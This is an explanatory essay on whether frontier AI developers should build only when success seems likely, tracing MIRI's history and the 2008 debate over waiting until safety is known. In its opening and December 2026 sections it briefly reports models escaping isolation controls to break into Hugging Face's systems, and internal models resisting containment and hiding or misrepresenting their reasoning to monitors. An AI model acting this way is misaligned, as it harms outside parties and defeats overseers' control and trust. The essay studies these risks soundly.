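# Whether developers should build advanced AI only when success seems likely

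## What it means to proceed only when success seems likely

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, repeatedly face the same decision. A company has trained a model stronger than any before it, and the tests look mostly good, but nobody can fully explain a few of the results. It must then decide whether to train the next model, which will be stronger still and which nobody can test until it exists. A common answer is that the company should go ahead only if success seems likely. Researchers have argued over versions of this rule since about 2000, when such systems were hypothetical. Some critics find the rule too weak, some find it too strict, and some think it does little good while rivals keep building.

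OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced such a choice in the summer of 2026. While it was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might be good enough at cyberattack to cross the company's highest danger threshold. In response, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while the company used smaller runs to gather "more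 evidence of alignment before proceeding". The announcement gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough.

### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It does not exist yet, but some people who build frontier models have expected it for years. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls realizing one night in mid-2023, after seeing early results on reasoning models, that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would arrive within a lifetime.

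Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend. These intentions can differ, so a system could do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else. A familiar alignment failure is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task its trainers had in mind.

Success means that a developer builds the system and it causes no irreversible catastrophe, including loss of human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties loss of control to the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This bar is low in one respect, because a system that temporarily puts many people out of work still counts as a success. Success also differs from alignment. A developer might succeed with a misaligned system by keeping it safely contained, or fail with a well-aligned one because thieves use it to cause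 a catastrophe.

To proceed means to train a more capable system, to use it inside the company, or to release it.

### Training, internal use and release

These are separate decisions, although companies long focused their safety tests on the last one. Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before any customer uses it.

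Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company can end the danger from using a model by no longer using it, but the weights remain after training stops, and someone may still steal them. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible" than the other two steps. A model can also do harm while its developers are still training or testing it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

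Internal use means that a developer uses a model for its own work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to be used this way first, and some never to be released. The reason is largely economic. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a company whose model can do their work gains a lead that helps it build the next model sooner. It may then prefer to keep the model from its competitors. Stix and colleagues warn in particular that a model with hidden aims could gather access and resources while doing the company's research, and that a few people could accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing. METR adds that employees might misuse the model.

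Releasing the model opens it to outside users, some of them malicious. Testing before release works best against this danger. The company can withdraw the model later, unless it has published the weights for anyone to copy.

OpenAI now has different safeguards for each step. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* prescribes sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale for release. The company now also expects developers to justify training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to have this documentation amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

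A company can hold back on one step and go ahead on another. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were using an unreleased system it calls Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, but that the company had no plans to release it. Restraint can also shift work from one model to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company tightened its security rules for Astra in August 2026, the computing power its reinforcement learning work devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, and that increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. News that a company has "paused" therefore means little unless it specifies which step and which models the pause covers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing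 the risk from a whole company at regular intervals instead of the usual practice of assessing a single model on the day of its release.

### Four blanks in the rule

"Build only if success seems likely" sounds definite, but it leaves four things open.

One question is how likely success must be. A 90 percent chance of dry weather is good enough for a picnic, but an airline needs better odds of landing safely. Companies' promises tend not to give a figure. OpenAI promises to slow or stop whenever going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk", without putting a number on "unacceptable". Writers who do give numbers differ by orders of magnitude.

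Another question is whose judgement counts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. So the people who decide also gain from going ahead. Governments have begun to make such judgements too. In June 2026 the US government moved to stop two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) points out that companies have huge commercial incentives, and that governments may make momentous decisions in secret with little public approval.

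The rule also doesn't specify the alternative to going ahead. If the alternative is never building the system, all the risk counts against going ahead, and the benefits people would forgo count in favour. If it is building the same system later, the decision depends on how much safer a delay would make it. If a rival will build the system anyway, the decision depends on relative risk, which is the danger a developer adds compared with what would happen if it held back and others did not. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a case in which a rival did step in. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's safety limits, and within hours OpenAI had announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. That case concerned the use of existing models, and it is harder to say whether a rival would fill the gap as readily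 when the decision is about training a new one.

Last, the rule does not specify whom it binds. It could be one company's private policy, an agreement among the leading companies, or a law that covers everyone, including companies in other countries.

People who accept the rule can therefore disagree about every real decision. Suppose two directors of the company in the opening example both accept it and agree from the same test results that the next model has a 97 percent chance of success. One thinks two more years of safety research would raise the figure to 99 percent, and votes to wait. The other thinks a less careful rival will build an equivalent model within the year, with a 90 percent chance of success, and votes to build. More testing would not settle this, because they already agree about what the tests show. They will disagree again about each later model as long as waiting would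 improve the odds somewhat and a less careful rival is close behind.

A loosely similar case arose in August 2026, though the two companies involved were judging different models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic's position was that its most capable models needed no pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also paused some work, halting training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of unauthorised behaviour.

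### Holding back alone or with others

Conditional restraint includes any rule under which a developer holds back unless it meets a stated safety condition. The condition may also depend on what rivals do.

Unilateral restraint means holding back regardless of what rivals do. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, which lasted weeks, were small examples. Rival-dependent restraint means holding back only while rivals do the same, or only while one's lead over them lasts. Fear of being overtaken strongly influences the industry. A researcher whose warning Fortune (2026) reported said companies keep building despite their worries because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Collective restraint means holding back together, by agreement or by law. OpenAI proposes a version of this that combines joint action among the companies with government measures that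 change incentives and make monitoring easier.

All three appeared within a day in September 2026, when the heads of the four largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the exchange. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allowed, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He also accepted that a safety regime would work fully only if authoritarian governments joined it. A person could agree with Amodei that slowing down would be safer for everyone and still conclude that no company should slow down much on its own.

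### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for every workday of human labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October these agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes. The estimated success rate also varied by type of task. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more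 than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy, but using a model internally now also affects how soon the next one arrives.

The companies also hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely.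 In internal tests, the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this. Others want the companies to stop training new models entirely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The sources are anonymous and the article gives no count of how many employees hold each opinion, so the doubters may or may not be a majority. The companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Mills also reports that no internal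 model yet far surpasses people in virtually every field, so the developers are making these choices before superintelligence exists, with models they already struggle to check.

### The main views

The views that dominate the debate fill in the four blanks differently.

- Nobody should build a superintelligence until its developers know that it is safe.
- Developers should advance in small steps, testing as they go, and stop when a model reaches a danger threshold for which they have no adequate safeguards.
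- A careful developer should continue if its rivals will, because its absence would leave the field to less careful ones.
- Waiting costs lives that superintelligence might save, so moderate odds of success can be enough.
- No one should build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and the consent of the public.
- The leading developers should slow down together, so that safety work can keep up with the models' capabilities.

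## Why the first advocates planned to build a friendly superintelligence themselves

The first organisation devoted to making superintelligence safe originally planned to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded it as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence. For most of the years since 2000, few of the people who feared superintelligence asked developers to hold back, largely because of what they expected of computers, rivals and governments.

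### From building fast to building safely

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2024), says that the founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. If that were true, the project would need no safety condition, and delay would only postpone the benefits. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose the institute gave on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A self-improving AI would rewrite its own program to become more intelligent, use that intelligence to improve the program again, and might continue far past the human level.

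The word "Friendly" suggests some doubt about the assumption, and in June 2001 Yudkowsky (2001) developed that doubt at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The treatise set out the design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent, and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the things that could wipe out humanity. But he expected these features to take less than a tenth of the programming effort that the rest of the AI would need, so the plan to build soon did not change.

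Yudkowsky lost this confidence in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008), he recalls looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realising that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he writes, he had not really believed that the project could fail. He had also argued that a developer who delays for safety will lose to developers who don't care about it. He now decided that he was not ready to write code, and concluded that one should not go ahead until one knows it is safe.

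This memoir was written six years later, but it fits what the institute did. MIRI dates its move to alignment research to around 2003. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about when to build the system, but the institute itself still meant to build it, and in April 2003 he was telling supporters that the institute needed bright programmers.

### The 2001 case against stopping

The fullest explanation from the time is the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky begins with a warning about comparing risks. Suppose one policy has a 5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether and a 95 percent chance of leading to a situation with a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, while another policy carries a 20 percent risk. People who find all such risks equally unacceptable may prefer the first policy because it offers some hope of complete safety, although its overall risk is 85.5 percent.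 The figures are illustrative. Applied to AI, this reasoning supports building only if a careful builder can reduce the risk to something like 20 percent.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that more computing power would make it easier to create an AI, but not a Friendly one. Researchers with more computing power would not need to be as clever to build an AI, but making it Friendly would still depend on understanding. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. While computers were weak, only brilliant people could build an AI, and he hoped that people that brilliant would also know how to make it Friendly. As computers improved, less able people would manage it, then any good hacker, and eventually someone might do it by accident. He therefore thought the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after AI became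 possible.

Yudkowsky thought a ban on AI development would be worse than useless. The United States and most other countries might obey it, but chips would keep improving, and the ability to build AI would pass to countries that ignored the ban, then to smaller groups, and then to "a lone hacker in a basement". The researchers most likely to care about Friendliness would have lost their lead. He thought stopping the progress of chips was no more realistic, and wrote that anyone who claimed to be able to do it should first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons as a test case.

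Yudkowsky was little more hopeful about regulation. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could enforce by verifying compliance. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code, under which those who didn't grasp the idea would produce code that only looked organised. He expected Congress to settle on rules that sounded reassuring but would not work, such as built-in commands that an AI could never override.

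This left what he called selective support: "pick the technology you like, then try to accelerate it". A small group could start on this immediately, but a ban or a law has no effect until its supporters have enough political power to pass it. The institute launched its own Friendly AI project and tried to persuade other AI projects to adopt its ideas.

The founders also wanted superintelligence for its benefits. Yudkowsky hoped it would bring a life without involuntary pain or death, and he thought a Friendly AI would help humanity survive other dangerous technologies, particularly nanotechnology. He thought AI should come first because success with nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe.

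The computing argument is incomplete. Careless builders gain from faster computers, but careful researchers might also gain from extra years to learn how to make an AI Friendly. Yudkowsky answered that a ban would cripple this research too, by driving AI projects out of public view and stopping academics from spreading the theory. That is plausible for a ban on all AI work, but much less so for a limit that covers only the largest systems and leaves safety research legal.

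### From a building plan to a call for a halt

Some of the evidence about later years comes from a debate that Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing critic of the plan, reopened on the forum LessWrong. Dai (2025) argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that building a Friendly AI was a bad plan even given what people knew at the time. The replies draw on both old documents and memories, which deserve different weight.

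One commenter pointed to a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky sums up the reasoning behind the institute: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

Two years later the commitment was weaker. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was less confident than Yudkowsky that the institute should try to build the system. Muehlhauser explained on MIRI's website that the two compromised when they revised the bylaws in early 2013. The institute would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would never need to build one, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit was likely to build AI first. But he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away. By then it would be hard to work out the mathematics of Friendly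 AI in time, and humanity would have to gamble on powerful AIs it had little reason to trust.

MIRI also changed its mind about what kind of AI to build. The early plan was for what its researchers later called a sovereign, an AI that would pursue humanity's good on its own judgement. Around 2016, according to a commenter who was unsure of the date, the aim became a more limited AI that would accept correction and carry out some task large enough to make the world stable. People could then solve the full problem of Friendliness. A commenter who posts as jessicata recalled discussions at MIRI about melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. When jessicata suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars instead, the answer was that the task had to be much bigger. An AI that destroyed everyone's chips would impose by force a halt that Yudkowsky had thought governments could never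 agree on.

Whether MIRI still intended to build such a system itself is disputed. Dai's post originally described a plan "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world", and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and their plan had always seemed to him to be to make technical progress on alignment, build a public field of research around it, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He thought MIRI might have leaned further towards building during the four or five years when it kept most of its research confidential. But he saw a huge difference between trying to take over the world and telling whoever is about to build a powerful AI what to do with it. Dai changed the wording to "world-altering" and replied that the post was mainly about a debate from more than 12 years earlier,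 before Habryka knew the institute. Dai also guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to help build something.

The documents support Dai's account of the 2000s, when the institute stated in its tax forms and treatise that it would build the system, and its co-founder said the same. Its 2013 bylaws leave that option open. For the later, task-performing AI, the only evidence of who was supposed to build it is people's recollections, which conflict.

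MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research in 2017, but its leaders announced in December 2020 that the work had "largely failed". MIRI spent two years looking for another plan and changed course in 2023. In January 2024, Bourgon announced that its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. He writes that until recently MIRI had more hope of a solution based on aligned AI, because such an agreement seemed so obviously difficult to get and enforce. It changed its mind because it lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public turned out to be more receptive than expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking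 the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research. MIRI has since drafted a treaty, and it admits in a short history of its work that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It has not given up on superintelligence altogether, since Bourgon would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one. Bourgon wrote that policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. The earlier plan to build a friendly superintelligence had also rested on a comparison with the alternatives.

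### The early alternatives

People proposed alternatives while MIRI was planning to build a friendly superintelligence. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that humanity should relinquish certain technologies, meaning never develop them. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's repeated use of the word "we". He replied that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger or make every nation a liberal democracy.

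Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted AI to go ahead under public control. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the institute was wrong to rely on researchers' good intentions. The breakthrough ideas might come from individuals who wanted to benefit everyone, but the organisations that paid for the machines would decide what the machines valued, which would be profit for a corporation and power for a government. He thought only a strong public movement and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules could prevent this. The institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. After the exchange, he accused its members of contempt for the democratic process.

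Other people wanted to make humans more intelligent first, so that wiser people would face the problem of AI. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had discussed enhancing human intelligence in 1993 as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. In 2004, Dai urged the institute to study human cognition, plan for enhancement and publicise the dangers of unsafe AI. Dai later proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, and trying to delay all significant AI efforts until those geniuses had grown up.

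Yudkowsky did not reject enhancement outright. Commenters under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quote a December 2002 message in which he offered to share all his ideas on the subject with anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year and sort out the legal problems with the US drug regulator. He wrote that nobody was taking enough notice for that to happen, and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that chips kept getting faster. In a later paper he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might switch jobs if someone found a good enhancement technique.

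Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection to Dai's proposal. Today's geniuses mostly do not work on making AI safe, and Byrnes thinks they have done more to advance unsafe AI. More geniuses would then speed up both kinds of work and bring the world to the same outcome sooner. The objection does not apply if governments hold AI back until the new geniuses are adults, but then most of the benefit would come from the delay, which requires the cooperation that MIRI thought impossible.

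Brian Tomasik argued for cooperation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thought there was a decent chance that governments would be the first to build human-level AI, and warned that an arms race between them could lead to more risk-taking, more hostile motives and more errors of judgement. He suggested that people who assess charities might therefore also consider a charity's indirect effects on international cooperation. But as Dai points out, Tomasik still suspected that research like MIRI's would do more good.

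### Why so few people argued for a pause

Dai also observed that for roughly the first 20 years of AI safety, until 2022, the field was almost united in trying to build safe superintelligence and hardly considered coordinating a pause. Apart from Dai's own writing, Tomasik's essay was the closest thing to an exception that Dai could find. Dai relied partly on AI tools for the search and does not fully trust its failure to find others.

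This description seems right for the people around MIRI, but it is too strong if applied to everyone, because Joy had already proposed going further than a pause in 2000. Yudkowsky had also answered Joy at length, so the founders considered stopping and rejected it. It is more puzzling that so few people reopened the question over the next two decades.

Commenters have proposed several explanations since 2025. One commenter thought the assumptions behind the plan were mostly unstated, but some of them were written down.

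The best-documented reason is what they expected about computing power. People who now propose a pause mostly want to enforce it by restricting large amounts of computing power, which makes little sense if a superintelligence will soon run on ordinary machines, as Yudkowsky expected in 2001. Hibbard wrote in 2003 that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations rather than the five-thousand-dollar computers on researchers' desks, and he was much closer to what happened. Yudkowsky's older view still has supporters. Byrnes thinks that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power and that people are already making progress on the ideas, in which case controls on chips would delay superintelligence only for a limited time.

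The first advocates also believed that very many groups might succeed in building a superintelligence. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that humanity might survive a contest among ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". This belief made a ban look hopeless. It also made the institute's own ambition look less absurd, because if a few clever people could build a superintelligence, those people could be at the institute. Both conclusions are weaker now that a handful of large companies lead the field, because there are fewer parties to restrain and a small nonprofit has little prospect of overtaking them.

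The founders also expected AI to go far beyond the human level very quickly. Yudkowsky's treatise discusses at length how to keep an AI Friendly through such a jump. Much later, commenters used the expected jump as an argument against a pause, which Yudkowsky had not done. They reason that people will support a pause only after spending some years with AI that is impressive enough to alarm them but not yet able to defeat them, and that a sudden jump would leave no such years. Some support comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggested in 2003 that Hibbard and the institute disagreed largely because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. The idea also fits what happened after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when the public could use a capable AI that was not a superintelligence and MIRI found people willing to listen.

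There is weaker evidence that early advocates kept quiet about a pause because they feared publicity would attract reckless builders. In 2001 Yudkowsky feared instead that publicity would frighten the public into demanding bad laws. The institute also sought attention by running an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. The fear of attracting builders appears in writing later. Tomasik worried in 2013 that talking too openly about an arms race might accelerate it, and in 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research by default, partly in case the results helped people build more capable AI. This fear may explain some of the advocates' silence about a pause in the 2010s, but not their plan in 2000 to build a friendly superintelligence themselves.

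The remaining belief was that governments and other institutions would not listen. Yudkowsky expressed versions of it in 2001 and 2002, and Muehlhauser did in 2013, so nobody made it up afterwards. It seems to have gone largely untested. MIRI addressed mostly technical audiences until 2023, although Hibbard's critique mentions a discussion about testimony to a congressional committee as early as 2003. The warm reception in 2023 shows that MIRI had misjudged how non-specialists would react, as Bourgon more or less admits. It does not prove that an earlier campaign would have worked, since politicians had seen ChatGPT by then.

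None of this fully explains the years just before 2022. Dai points out that Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, did not share the assumptions about computing power and sudden jumps, and that more people came to think like him as modern machine learning succeeded. This group did not campaign for a pause either. One commenter suggested that a pause makes sense only once there is a race to stop. Dai replied that people could have prepared for one by building institutions and admitting publicly that alignment research might fail.

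Yudkowsky still held the old view in November 2021. An anonymous questioner asked him whether the outlook was bleak for technical reasons or because people could not coordinate. He answered that the reasons were technical, and that even a handful of major governments could not prevent someone else from building the AI between three months and two years later unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner replied that this sounded like a coordination problem.

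### Whether the plan sped up the race

Dai makes several complaints about the building plan. One is that a small team could never be confident enough of its own work to switch the system on. Another, with the widest consequences, is that the plan "predictably inspired others (such as DeepMind and OpenAI) to join the race" and drowned out people who wanted to stop the race.

Dai's account of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, relies on an article about its co-founder Shane Legg. According to Dai's summary, a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 introduced Legg to the idea of human-level AI, and DeepMind was founded in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who also donated to the institute. Dai's post does not describe a similar chain of events for OpenAI.

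Byrnes replies that Dai treats two separate decisions as one. Yudkowsky tried to build a Friendly AI, and he also told everyone how important and dangerous superintelligence would be. The talk and the introduction to Thiel were part of the second effort, which Yudkowsky could have pursued without trying to build anything, just as MIRI could have worked on its AI without publicity. Byrnes doubts that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, started the company to beat MIRI to superintelligence. He thinks it likelier that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach. Byrnes accepts that the warnings about superintelligence probably brought it closer, but says they also helped create the field of alignment and that Dai had asked for more of them in 2004.

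Byrnes was not around at the time, and describes his comment as a quarter devil's advocacy. But a 2008 exchange supports him on one point, since Legg at least did not regard the institute as a rival to beat. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, two years before DeepMind existed, Legg told Yudkowsky that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. The institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so it was unlikely to succeed first.

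In the same exchange, Yudkowsky answered that AI researchers kept telling him someone else would win if he delayed, and that they wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out. His warnings did little to hold Legg back. Legg had heard the case for solving safety first from its most forceful advocate, but he thought that approach would lose the race, and he went on to help found a leading AI company.

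The two decisions were also less separate in practice than Byrnes suggests. The selective support of 2001 included both the institute's own project and an effort to win over other builders. Someone who accepted the argument that AI was coming anyway, and that careful people should build it first, could apply it to a new company as easily as to MIRI. The plan could plausibly have encouraged others this way, but nobody in the discussion named a founder who reasoned like this because of MIRI.

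Byrnes's distinction also does less to answer the charge that the plan crowded out calls to stop. Dai recalls that an effort to promote human enhancement ahead of AI seemed to be gaining momentum around 2011 and then faded. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI contributed, but admits having no direct evidence. Another commenter offered a more mundane explanation. When they told people in recent years that enhancement needed money and talent, some assumed that MIRI was already working on it.

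## The view that nothing should be built until it is known to be safe

In 2008 Yudkowsky still wanted to build a friendly superintelligence, but he thought nobody should build one without knowing it would be safe. He explained this condition in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, his memoir of how he changed his mind. Much of the essay is about pride and embarrassment, but it also contains an argument, and critics have attacked most of its steps.

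### The argument of 2008

A project can be the best one available and still be unsafe. Yudkowsky had thought his plans compared well with those of his rivals, but he came to see the comparison as irrelevant, because what an AI does depends on its own design, however bad the other designs are. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve".

Good reasons for taking a risk do not reduce it either. Yudkowsky had once argued carefully for tolerating the chance of a basic mistake, but he later saw that the mistake would have killed him however good his arguments were. He was right, but waiting can also end badly, however good the reasons for it. A commenter, billswift, replied that people can take the best possible course and still lose, and that all they can do is improve their odds. Yudkowsky's point works better as a warning about self-deception. He thought that AI researchers found it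 easy to imagine a competitor beating them, and much harder to imagine their own mistake killing everyone.

The most important step in the argument is that someone who does not understand how minds work cannot tell which designs are fatal, and so cannot estimate how dangerous it is to go ahead without that understanding. Yudkowsky gave his own 1997 proposals as an example. They seemed worth the risk when he wrote them, but deadly once he knew more. When he raised such problems with other researchers, they answered that he could not be sure their designs would fail. He compared this to asking "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?"

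The lottery comparison works only if very few of the possible AI designs are safe. People expect a ticket to lose because they know that few win. If nobody knew how many won, a buyer's ignorance would be no reason to expect a loss. Similarly, a person who knows little about AI might overestimate the danger as easily as underestimate it. Yudkowsky mentions the "smallness of the target" in the essay but does not argue for it. Another commenter, timtyler, thought common sense suggested a range of better and worse outcomes rather than a simple pass or fail, and cited a 2008 survey that apparently put the risk of the worst kind of failure before 2100 at 5 percent.

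Yudkowsky concluded that only one rule could have saved him while he was still ignorant: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He wrote that the many clever arguments for stepping on ground that might contain a landmine all sound less clever after the explosion.

### Whether it helps to arrive first

Legg objected in the comments that a team which insists on solving safety first will probably not be the first to build a powerful AI. He also doubted that anyone could solve safety in the abstract, because a team with no concrete AI design would probably miss important things.

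The most direct reply to Legg came from Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Nesov told him that unless Legg knew his plan led to a good outcome, "there is no point in getting there faster". Builders who plan to launch an AI only when they know that it is Friendly cannot carry out that plan sooner by leaving out the Friendly part. They would be carrying out a different plan, which Nesov expected to end in disaster.

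Legg answered that disasters can be more or less likely. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought the idea of AI safety was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of these researchers was going to switch on such a machine, Legg would prefer one that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its builders had never considered safety. He therefore wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

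Nesov did not think that last-minute precautions would improve the odds enough to matter. Suppose someone has found 100 bits of a 150-bit secret key. Finding ten more makes a correct guess of the rest about a thousand times more likely, but the chance is still only about one in a trillion, up from one in a quadrillion. If AI safety is like this, a fairly careful builder fails almost as surely as a careless one. Legg's position makes sense if partial safety work can reduce the risk from, say, 95 percent to 60 percent. Neither had evidence about which description was right, and nobody had built anything close to a powerful AI that could be used to check.

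Yudkowsky replied to Legg that doing the right thing is what the whole AI has to do, so engineers cannot add it as a module. He also wrote that a researcher could in theory think about both the rivals and the problem, but he thought that in practice people who worried about running out of time would never see how hard the problem was. Carl Shulman, who worked on strategy at MIRI, was less absolute. He wrote that it is "not wrong" to cut some precautions to beat a more reckless competitor, but that the reasoning fails when people apply it in a biased way.

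A commenter called Yvain argued that an AI built with incomplete knowledge of Friendliness was still more likely to be Friendly than one whose builders had never thought about it. Yvain concluded that a careful team should keep doing research only as long as it could still beat its rivals, and supposed that Yudkowsky must have a lot of contempt for his competitors if he planned to continue until he was completely satisfied.

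Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He argued that people above a certain level of intelligence would not make this mistake. Researchers who rushed ahead would choose vague and wasteful methods, which would slow them down a lot, and any who became good enough to succeed would also see the danger and stop. He called this the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. A later commenter, William_Quixote, pointed out that very intelligent people can accept risks to others that Yudkowsky would not, and that an institution can push its members to act against their own judgement.

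Yudkowsky's hope has not held up well. The companies that now lead the field, including Legg's DeepMind, did not wait for a theory of Friendliness.

### What would count as knowing

A commenter called Alex U. objected early on to the word "know", arguing that even the water wheel has some tiny chance of leading to humanity's downfall. If developers had to prove a technology completely safe before using it, they would theorise forever while someone less careful built it.

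Yudkowsky favored mathematical proof but was not asking for certainty. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) collects his earlier remarks on proof. In 2005 he said that no known program could prove a computer chip design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but that people can choose the intermediate steps and a machine can then verify the whole proof. Such a proof is still not certain, because the mathematical system behind it might contain a contradiction. Even so, he wrote in 2008 that provably correct or provably non-catastrophic self-modification was the only way he could see to hit such a small target.

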